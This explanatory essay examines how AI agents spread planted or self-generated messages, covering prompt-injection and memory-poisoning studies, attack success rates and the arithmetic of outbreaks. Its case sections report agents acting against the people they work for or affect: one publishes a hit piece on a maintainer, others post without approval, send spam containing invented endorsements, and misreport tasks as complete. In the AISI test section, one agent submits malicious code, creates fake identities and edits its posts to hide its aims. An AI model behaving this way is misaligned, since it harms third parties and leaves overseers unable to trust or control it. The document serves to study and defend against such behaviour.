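*Share-Borne AI Virus* counts how many assistants kept the attacker's goal and how many also kept the means of spreading it. An assistant that kept only the goal had a false belief or a new habit, while one that kept both could infect others as the attacker intended. The gap was widest for DeepSeek, where 98% of assistants kept the goal but only 71% kept both. Assistants often preserved the goal but reworded the instruction meant to spread it. A test that counted only working copies of the attack would therefore have missed more than a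 quarter of the DeepSeek assistants that had taken on the attacker's goal.

The writing step slowed the goal's spread the most. Infected assistants included the goal in 69% of the files they wrote and reproduced the instruction word for word in 55%. For Luna and Kimi, both figures were about half as high. An assistant asked for a meeting agenda has little reason to mention a preference for Coca-Cola, so a belief can stay in its memory without being passed on.

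The experiment does not show how far a claim would spread by itself, because the attacker's service kept putting the goal back into files along with everything else. A made-up preference is also quite different from an accusation. An assistant can add a favourite drink to its notes about a user without contradicting anything, whereas a reader told that a named man is dangerous may ask who said so. But an urgent warning also gives the reader more reason to pass it on.

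*Mind Viruses*, a 2026 paper by Vassilis Papadopoulos and colleagues, comes closer to studying belief. The researchers evolved ideas as well as instructions for actions, and spread them through teams of coding agents and through simple chains in which each agent talks to the next. They developed a separate starting text for each ideology or action. Unlike an ordinary rumour, an idea in such a chain still begins as text designed to spread.

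Defences against copying give only partial protection against false claims. The Morris II detector looks for text that a draft shares with its sources, so it could miss a reworded claim. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a classifier that checks each note, before the assistant saves it, for instructions that seem to come from someone other than the user. The classifier flagged every infected memory from the main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless notes that resembled instructions. This kind of check may miss a bare statement such as "this supplier is a fraud", because the statement contains no instruction. To catch such claims, the assistant would have to record where each claim came from and keep that record for as long as it keeps the claim.

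### How fast a message can spread

Epidemiologists describe the growth of an outbreak by its reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. The same idea applies to a message that agents forward:

R = contacts × share read by an agent × share that obey and forward

In an invented example, each infected agent sends the message to 50 contacts. Agents read 40% of those messages, and 10% of the agents that read one obey and forward it. R is then 50 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2, so each infected agent infects two more. The first agent leads to 2 new infections, then 4, 8, 16 and 32, for a total of 63 infected agents after five rounds, counting the first.

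Suppose a safeguard stops 80% of the forwarded messages. Each carrier then reaches 10 contacts instead of 50, and R falls to 0.4, so the outbreak dies out even though the safeguard misses one message in five. The expected total number of carriers is 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7.

A safeguard only needs to bring R below 1, so it does not have to be perfect. When R is 2, stopping just over half of the forwards is enough. In the 30-assistant runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each assistant infected early on infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. By the same arithmetic, blocking between 23% and 52% of those transmissions at random would have brought the average down to 1.

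An outbreak that dies out can still do harm. In the invented example, the 1.7 carriers would still send about 17 messages in total. If the message is a false accusation, about 17 people receive it in the name of someone they know. The formula also counts only the agents that forward the message. People who read the accusation can also spread it, and no limit on agents would prevent that.

The calculation assumes that every contact is new. In a real office, colleagues write to the same people, so the second round of messages mostly reaches assistants that have already seen the text. A closed group of 51 people who all write to one another could never have 63 carriers. Infections in the simulated outbreaks likewise rose by about one assistant every two time steps instead of doubling, and R fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out.

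The spread can also be uneven, which an average doesn't show. In the larger runs, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. The three biggest spreaders were each the assistant whose files the others read most. Defenders could therefore screen the most widely shared files first. But an attacker who happened to start with one of the biggest spreaders would infect far more assistants than the average suggests.

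Luck matters most at the start of an outbreak. In the invented example, even with R at 2, the first carrier would have about a 13% chance of converting none of its 50 contacts, and the outbreak would die out early about 19% of the time. So a single failed attempt is poor evidence that a network is safe.

The formula also assumes that an agent forwards the message all at once. That fits an agent told to email everyone it knows, but not Morris II, whose planted email stays in the mailbox and may be copied into any later draft. For Morris II, R depends on how long the email remains there and how many different people the owner writes to in that time. Deleting old mail would lower R without making the model any more resistant.

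Finally, using a single R assumes that all agents are alike. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, works through a case with hypothetical inputs and two groups of agents, neither of which could sustain an outbreak alone. Because each group also infects the other, the combined growth factor is 1.092, and the outbreak can keep going. Isolating the agents from outside messages and limiting what they store reduces the growth factor to 0.381. A company that counts only infections among its own agents could miss this kind of outbreak. If every carrier converts an average of 0.6 agents in its own company and 0.5 in a partner company, and the partner's carriers do the same in return, each carrier produces 1.1 new carriers, but the company would count only 0.6 and expect the outbreak to die out.

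## Agents that published with no attacker involved

In most of the cases so far, an outsider wanted the agent to send the message. But agents also publish things their owners never asked for when nobody has planted an instruction or posed as the owner. Even a model that could perfectly tell its owner's words from a stranger's might do this, so an approval step is useful even when there is no attacker.

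### An article about a maintainer who declined code

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Because of a surge in poor machine-written contributions, its volunteer maintainers require a person who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request to make part of the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed it, explaining that the task was for human contributors. He describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

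The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and wrote an article of about 1,100 words accusing him by name of prejudice, insecurity and guarding a "little fiefdom". It published the article on its own website, then linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The agent's log, *Two Hours of War* (2026), covers the events from the submission to the article. In it, the agent lists the attack under "Counterattack", gives "Research is weaponizable" as one lesson, and includes watching whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down" as one of its next steps.

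The article's main argument was that Shambaugh had got his own 25% speed-up accepted but had rejected the agent's 36% speed-up. The article omitted his reason for closing the request. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh explains that he had found the improvement himself and written it up as an exercise for new contributors, which took longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the gain was fragile and varied between machines, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone. He also says the article presented invented details as fact.

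Shambaugh is a real person, unlike the man in Ash's false accusation, and many strangers read what the agent wrote about him. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its article. This is only his impression, but it suggests that the article persuaded some readers. The news site Ars Technica then ran a story that attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh, and later admitted that AI had made them up. The agent posted an apology but left the article online.

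### What the operator had asked for

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the article appeared, and Shambaugh published their statement with his own analysis. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, open pull requests, and blog often about its work so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. The agent therefore had general permission to publish, although the operator says they never told it to attack Shambaugh.

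The agent had no instruction to seek permission either. When it reported that someone had commented on one of its requests, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator did not read the article before it was published. After the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator's only correction was "you should act more professional".

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. This agent's file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and called the agent a "scientific programming God". It also contained a rule against being an "asshole", but the agent still published the article. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate wording people normally use to get a model past its safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the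 lines about standing down and free speech were added or changed, so the agent may have written some of the instructions behind the attack itself.

A hidden human instruction cannot be ruled out. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted a chatbot to write it. He notes that the code, the article and the apology all appeared during a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity, and that the long posts appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them.

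This is good evidence that software wrote the article, but weaker evidence of who had the idea. The operator could message the agent throughout, and a one-line order would have left the same public traces, because outsiders can see what the agent did on GitHub but not what the operator typed to it. The operator's denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently with a "not" left out.

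Shambaugh thinks that whether the operator wanted the attack makes little difference to the people such an article might target, since either way harassment has become easy and hard to trace. But it does affect whether requiring the operator's approval would have helped. An operator who wanted the attack would have approved it, while an inattentive one might have stopped it, if they had been willing to read drafts.

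### A reply on Meta's internal forum

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent did so and then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to internal communications and an incident report seen by The Information. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer was supposed to see the answer.

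An employee followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours Meta staff could reach company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that "no user data was mishandled". Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* cites a source who said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Meta's internal report mentioned other contributing problems besides the forum post but did not specify them.

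The engineer had asked only for an analysis, but the agent also posted it. Neither The Verge nor Engadget reports whether the agent had been told to ask before posting or whether its software had a setting that should have made it wait, so it is unclear whether the agent broke a rule. The Verge adds that the engineer might have planned to post the answer anyway. In that case, the agent's fault was posting it before the engineer could check it, which is less serious than publishing something nobody wanted published.

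Clayton argued that the agent had only answered a question, as a person might have, and that the employee who followed the advice could have checked it. A footer identified the author as automated, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this. These points shift some of the blame, but the footer did not show whether anyone had read the answer before the agent posted it, and a colleague could reasonably assume that the engineer who ran the agent had done so.

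### Thank-you emails that nobody wanted

AI Village, a project run by the nonprofit Sage, gives AI agents their own computers, email accounts and a shared chat, and sets them real-world goals while the public watches. On 22 December 2025 the organisers asked ten agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week, for a variety of people. The task required the agents to contact people, because an act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

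The agents mostly sent email. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the organisers' message and includes a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to which the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited messages to developers and educators. On Christmas Day, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language, to thank him for his work. Pike responded in a public post and said he could not remember when he had last been so angry.

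Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the project's public logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. The agent got Pike's address from the record of a code change on GitHub. Over about six minutes it filled in the message, clicked send and checked that the number of emails in its sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. Then it declared the act complete and began looking for its next recipient.

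The organisers had asked for confirmation that the recipient was pleased, but the agent confirmed that the email had gone out. GPT-5.2 made the required confirmation less likely by putting "no reply needed" in the subject line of a thank-you note to The Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches research computing. By Christmas Day the agents had received one clearly warm answer, from a chair-caning business. They had also heard from Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, who wrote "Stop", and from the programmer Dan Abramov, who called the emails spam.

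The organisers had authorised contact with strangers and had not told the agents to ask before sending anything. They published their instructions and the agents' logs, so a secret order to email Pike is much less likely than a secret order to attack Shambaugh. The harm to any one recipient was small, mostly lost time and irritation. Some of the anger was directed at Anthropic, which had no part in the project, because the emails carried its model's name.

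On 26 December the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents had already begun preparing contributions to software projects instead, and 37 minutes later Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, also banned pull requests and comments on GitHub. He told Willison that the team should probably have acted sooner, when the agents began emailing organisations.

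Willison first thought an instruction was a weak remedy when the organisers could switch off the email accounts. He then realised that an agent with a web browser could register for a free account elsewhere. According to the summary, the agents followed the new rule. They built a web form where people could request help and asked Binksmith to approve it, but got no answer that day.

### Endorsements that nobody gave

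The emails Binksmith had in mind were worse in one respect, because many were untrue. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (November 2025), Tekofsky examined about 300 emails that four Claude agents in the project had tried to send to charities and games journalists over two weeks, and found that most contained factual errors or inventions. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

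Some of the emails promoted an online tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, which an agent had built when the goal was to reduce global poverty. Two representatives of the charity Heifer International replied and turned the tool down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. Later emails said that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, when in fact another agent had, and eventually that the charity was deploying it around the world.

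No attacker planted this false claim, but it spread between agents much as a planted one would. Claude Opus 4.1 had received one of the refusals and interpreted it correctly. Although its memory file held both the refusal and Sonnet's claim of validation, Opus repeated the claim in dozens of emails. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the models' written reasoning, so it is hard to say whether the agents were lying or had failed to notice the contradiction.

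The agents also promoted a puzzle game they had made, and this time no misread refusal explains their false claims. Most of them wrote accurate emails at first but began making things up after five to ten emails. They invented user numbers, testimonials from teachers, and a rollout by "major healthcare organizations nationwide". GPT-5 sent only seven emails and showed a similar pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful. Because the other models sent so few emails, Tekofsky could not establish that the Claude agents were unusually prone to making false claims.

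The organisers had asked for a popular game and for less poverty, and neither goal required false statements. The false statements misled the recipients, and Heifer had its name attached to a product it had rejected. Willison objected that counting the errors missed the point, since agents will always make mistakes and the real fault lay in letting them email strangers without human review. Pike's case partly supports him, because Pike did not complain that the email was inaccurate, so even a perfect check for false statements would not have stopped it.

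### A security test that reached a real project

The most serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well agents could hack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. The models are not available to the public under these conditions. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

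Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst Mythos 5 run, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, apparently as a way to solve its challenge. It researched the maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the request in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also attempted prompt injection by leaving instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them.

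AISI had authorised the agents to solve the simulated challenge and to download tools for it. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The institute had also not warned them against manipulating people, because it assumed that the models' training made a warning unnecessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but this cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents did the same in other runs where they had everything they needed.

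The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, although GitHub had to help clear up what the agent left behind. AISI staff noticed only when their general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring."

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up. The same month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research.

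AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, did not establish how far Mythos 5 had recognised that it was dealing with real people. In its incident report, AISI described the evidence on this as mixed. It also cautioned that it had seen only a few events, under very specific conditions, and could not yet say how likely such behaviour was outside testing.

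## How often agents meet planted instructions and how often they obey

In December 2025, OpenAI published a demonstration in which an AI agent sent a resignation letter that its user hadn't asked for. The agent was part of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, and could click and type in the user's accounts. The user's inbox held a planted email with instructions to send the letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

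Another language model wrote the email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained that model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a model earns a reward when an attempt works. Before settling on an attack, the model could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the Atlas agent on it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model then revised the draft and tried again, often several times.

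That record gave the attacker far more information than a pass or fail result would. OpenAI does not show users its models' full reasoning, so outside attackers lack this information. Most earlier automated attackers could only get an agent to produce a particular phrase or make a single unwanted tool call. This attacker could steer an agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that OpenAI had not seen from its human testers or in outside reports.

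OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent's model on the attacks, focusing on those that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model. It published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders could not tell how much the update helped.

OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams, which change as people learn to recognise them. Training makes a model less likely to obey planted text but cannot guarantee that it never will. OpenAI also advises users to give narrow instructions, because a request to do whatever the inbox requires makes it easier for a stranger to direct the agent by email.

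The demonstration shows that such an attack can work. The risk to an ordinary owner also depends on how often an agent reads planted instructions and how often it obeys the ones it reads.

### Instructions already on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched pages from 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss such attacks.

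The researchers confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample. The study's larger total of 11,722 pages includes some that the researchers found by searching specifically for injections on Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines. That total therefore cannot be used to estimate how common injections are.

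Most of the 15,387 instructions in the combined collection were meant to disrupt or deter AI systems. Some had more than one aim, so the counts below add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Instructions | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | Produce random or endless text |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not reuse this material |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | Include a particular word in the response |
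| Replacing the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | Praise a product or treat the page as authoritative |
| Stealing data | 13 | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets |

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample, and the most common targets were programs that collect web pages in bulk. Only 220 instructions, on 127 pages, came from comments, the route used against Comet, and similar user contributions.

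Few of the instructions asked an agent to send anything. The closest were 598 traps that told an AI visitor to contact an outside address or otherwise reveal itself. Another 2,499 asked for a telltale response, such as a specified word in a sign-up form or forum post. An agent that complied would let a stranger alter a message it sent in its owner's name, although the stranger only wanted to identify it as a machine.

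The search could find only instructions that resembled known attacks. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found were direct commands to replace the model's task, but this partly reflects the phrases they searched for. A keyword search could easily have missed the planted issues in the GitHub connector and GitLost cases, which read like ordinary messages. A public archive also contains no private email, where the Atlas agent encountered its instructions.

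The researchers measured obedience in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing planted instructions. They supplied the pages in four formats. The highest rate of obedience was 8%, among smaller models reading plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Plain text removes the clues that a passage came from, say, a hidden comment rather than the body of an article.

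From these figures, an agent that opened 1,000 pages a day, chosen at random from the archive, would meet a page with planted instructions roughly once every 124 days. If it obeyed 1% of the time, it would obey about once in 34 years, most likely by producing nonsense. But agents do not choose pages at random, and an attacker who knows an owner's email address can get instructions to the agent by email today. The owner's risk therefore depends much more on whether anyone targets them, or the places their agent reads, than on how common injections are across the web.

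### How a benchmark scores an attack

Researchers usually measure how often agents obey planted instructions in simulated offices, where agents can't send real email. A well-known example is AgentDojo, the benchmark that Wen and colleagues used to test how timing affects an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues released it in 2024 with 97 user tasks in simulated email, chat, banking and travel services.

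Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The user might ask for a summary of the week's appointments while the attacker wants a file emailed to an outside address. The test software places the attacker's text in something the agent must read, such as a calendar entry, and lets the agent work. It then inspects the simulated mailbox and counts the attack as successful if the email is there, whatever the agent told the user. It also checks whether the agent completed the user's task, because an agent that refused to do anything would resist every attack but be useless.

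In the 2024 AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best-performing agents, and 8% of the time when a second program screened for injections. They rarely worked when the attacker's goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing a login code. Developers have since replaced the models tested several times, so these results don't show how often current agents obey planted instructions.

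Benchmarks with fixed attacks also become less useful as developers train models on similar text. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can make it look stronger than it is. They examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden help from a model. The published attack success rates for most of these defences were close to zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using reinforcement learning, other automated searches and human testers, success rates rose above 90% for most of them. Participants in a public competition defeated all of the defences.

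The paper shows that a defence's score against old attacks is a poor guide to how it will fare against an attacker who studies it. It does not show that 90% of attacks on real agents would work, because the attackers in the paper had time and many attempts, and a criminal may have less of both.

### Competitions and automated attackers

In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large public competition that tested whether attackers could hijack a complete agent without the user noticing, as in Dana's case. Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing, designed the competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

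In the competition, 464 attackers made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, an average of nearly 600 each, and succeeded at least once against every model. The result shows that determined people can get past any of these models, but not how often attempts succeed. Gray Swan benefits when companies worry about such attacks, while the developers who took part had the opposite interest, which makes the result more credible.

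Automated attackers may be more effective than people. In a reconstruction of an earlier injection contest, GPT-Red, the automated attacker that later discovered self-copying messages, found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI does not report how many attempts each side made, so GPT-Red may have done better partly because it tried more often. Even so, a model that resists human attackers in a competition could be vulnerable to a well-funded attacker with a similar program.

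GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It tried attacks on a simulation first, then used the best one on the real machine. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against other models, rewarding GPT-Red for successful attacks and the other models for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 to resist such attacks. An early version of GPT-Red had found that planted text could imitate the target model's private reasoning, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify the source of a text partly by its style. Attacks of this kind worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

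### What developers report about recent models

The newest figures come mainly from system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for GPT-Red's attacks and for 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports on the previous model. For Anthropic's models, VentureBeat summarises the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and the vendor blog Digital Applied (2026) gives a June figure for Claude Fable 5.

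| Model | Test | How the result was counted | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | One attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
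| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | At least one success in 200 attempts | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, against an attacker that adapts | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's planted instructions | Average per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red's planted instructions | Average per attempt | 0.21% | OpenAI |
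| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's collected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's collected attacks, with safeguards | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% | OpenAI |

Comparing models within one test is fairly safe. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in both of OpenAI's comparisons, and Fable 5 improved on Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 2.09% in the same coding test. Comparing results from different tests is not safe. Opus 4.6, for example, appears immune if judged only by its coding result, but defenceless if judged only by its result for operating a screen over 200 attempts.

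The two results for GPT-6 Astra look far apart partly because OpenAI counted them differently. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 3% of the time, still well below 8.5%. The most likely reason for the rest of the gap is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, so those attacks were more familiar than the ones people had devised for Gray Swan. The Gray Swan attacks date from April 2026 or earlier, months before Astra's release in September, so the 8.5% measures how well old attacks carry over to a new model. Attackers who worked on Astra directly might do better.

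An attack success rate such as Fable 5's 0.41% means little unless the developer states whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% is the share of single attempts that worked, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the attacker would succeed in only about one scenario in 244.

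Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result to date on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. That result does not show whether Mythos 5 beats GPT-6 Astra, which came out later. A fair comparison would need the same attacks, the same number of attempts and equivalent safeguards.

Developers have released newer models since. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the card's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was at first weaker against jailbreaks. Neither finding shows how well the model resists planted text, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the user. Fable 5's figure may not hold for Claude Fable 5.2 either.

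According to VentureBeat, Google described Gemini 3's resistance to prompt injection only as an improvement on earlier models and gave no absolute rate, which leaves outsiders less to compare. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of up to 92% for a group of models that included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on a Gray Swan test with especially strong attacks. These results are too old to show how Gemini 4 performs.

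### Results for sending and posting

Most published rates combine several kinds of harm. Gray Swan's attacks on GPT-6 Astra, for example, included theft, destruction of data and unauthorised payments. An agent might refuse to transfer money but agree to post a comment, so a combined rate is only a rough guide to how often agents obey instructions to post or send something externally. OpenAI ran two tests on GPT-6 Astra that come closer to measuring this.

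In one OpenAI test, the agent had a browsing task and no internet connection, but could reach a simulated message board. The board held posts urging it to disclose private information, promise favours or approve improper access. Almost every agent found the board, as OpenAI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

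OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke the behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. If OpenAI based those revisions on how GPT-5.6 Sol responded, the test would also exaggerate the difference between the models, because the posts would target Sol's weaknesses more than Astra's. Zenity's experiment on a real forum produced no comparable rate.

The other test measured "unauthorized external communication" in simulated workplace software, including email and messaging. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 12.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 1.7%. When OpenAI added its normal instructions about when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 8.4% and 1.4%.

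OpenAI made these tasks difficult with ambiguous requests, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, not with injected instructions. The failures therefore resemble the agent that posted an answer on Meta's internal forum more than the one that resigned. They matter here because, with or without an injection, the owner sees an email that should not have gone out.

### What repetition does to a small rate

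An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance of failing all 100 times is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
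|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a model becomes ten times less likely to obey a planted instruction, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is a serious obstacle when each attempt requires a new account or risks discovery, but a small one when the attacker only has to send more email.

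Repeated attack attempts are not independent, and treating them as if they were can overstate how often attacks succeed. The Decoder reports that very strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

One reason is that some tasks are harder to exploit than others. Suppose attacks have a 2% chance of working in half of a company's tasks and no chance in the other half. The average is 1%, from which the formula predicts a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task succeeds. The actual chance is about 43%, because in half the tasks no number of attempts is enough. Applying the formula to the average overstates the attacker's chances whenever success rates differ between tasks.

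Attackers are more likely to succeed if they learn from their failures, as Negev did with Ash. They can also learn in private, as GPT-Red did before it approached the real vending machine, so the owner may see only a single, successful attempt. Defenders can cut a series of attempts short, as Moltbook did when it suspended Zenity's account.

The same problem affects tests in which every attack fails. The outside firm that attacked Claude Code failed in all 720 attempts. If those attempts were independent, a true success rate of about 0.4% would still produce 720 failures 5% of the time, so the test could not rule out a rate that low. But the firm built the attempts from only 72 scenarios. If all the attempts in a scenario tended to succeed or fail together, the test would be closer to 72 independent attempts and could not rule out a rate of about 4%.

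An attacker who does not care which agent obeys can also send one message to many owners. Suppose 10,000 people use the same email agent and a planted message has a 0.21% chance of working on each. On average, 21 agents would obey. If the agents responded independently, almost every such campaign would succeed against some of them, usually between 10 and 35. But copies of one model reading the same text will often respond alike. In the extreme case, all 10,000 would obey in 0.21% of campaigns and none would obey in the rest. A success rate averaged over many different attacks would be the same in both cases, but a company running the 10,000 agents would need to prepare for them very differently.

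## Requiring a person to approve what goes out

Even a model that rarely obeys planted instructions may send something harmful if attackers try often enough. The argument for making a person approve outgoing messages has four steps:

1. Models sometimes obey text that strangers have planted.
2. An owner often cannot take back a message once the agent has sent it.
3. Much of the harm falls on third parties, who never agreed to the agent's use.
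4. A short check before sending costs little compared with that harm.

If all four hold, software should stop each outward action at an approval step until a person accepts or rejects it.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. Nobody can reliably recall an email from a stranger's inbox, and deleting a public post doesn't remove copies of it. The third step also distinguishes sending messages from most of what agents do. An owner who lets an agent work on their own files mainly risks their own property. If the man Ash falsely accused had been real, he would have had no say in Ash's setup.

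The argument also applies when no attacker is involved, as with the article about Scott Shambaugh.

The fourth step is the weak one. It clearly holds for a single message, but whether it holds for thousands depends on how long each check takes and how often the reviewer notices a problem.

### Who answers for the message

Approval also makes a person accountable for the message. When an agent posted wrong advice on Meta's internal forum, nothing showed whether the engineer had read it first. A record that a named person had approved that exact text would have settled the question.

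A company may be held responsible for its agent's message whether or not anyone approved it, because courts and legislators have been unwilling to let companies blame their software. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

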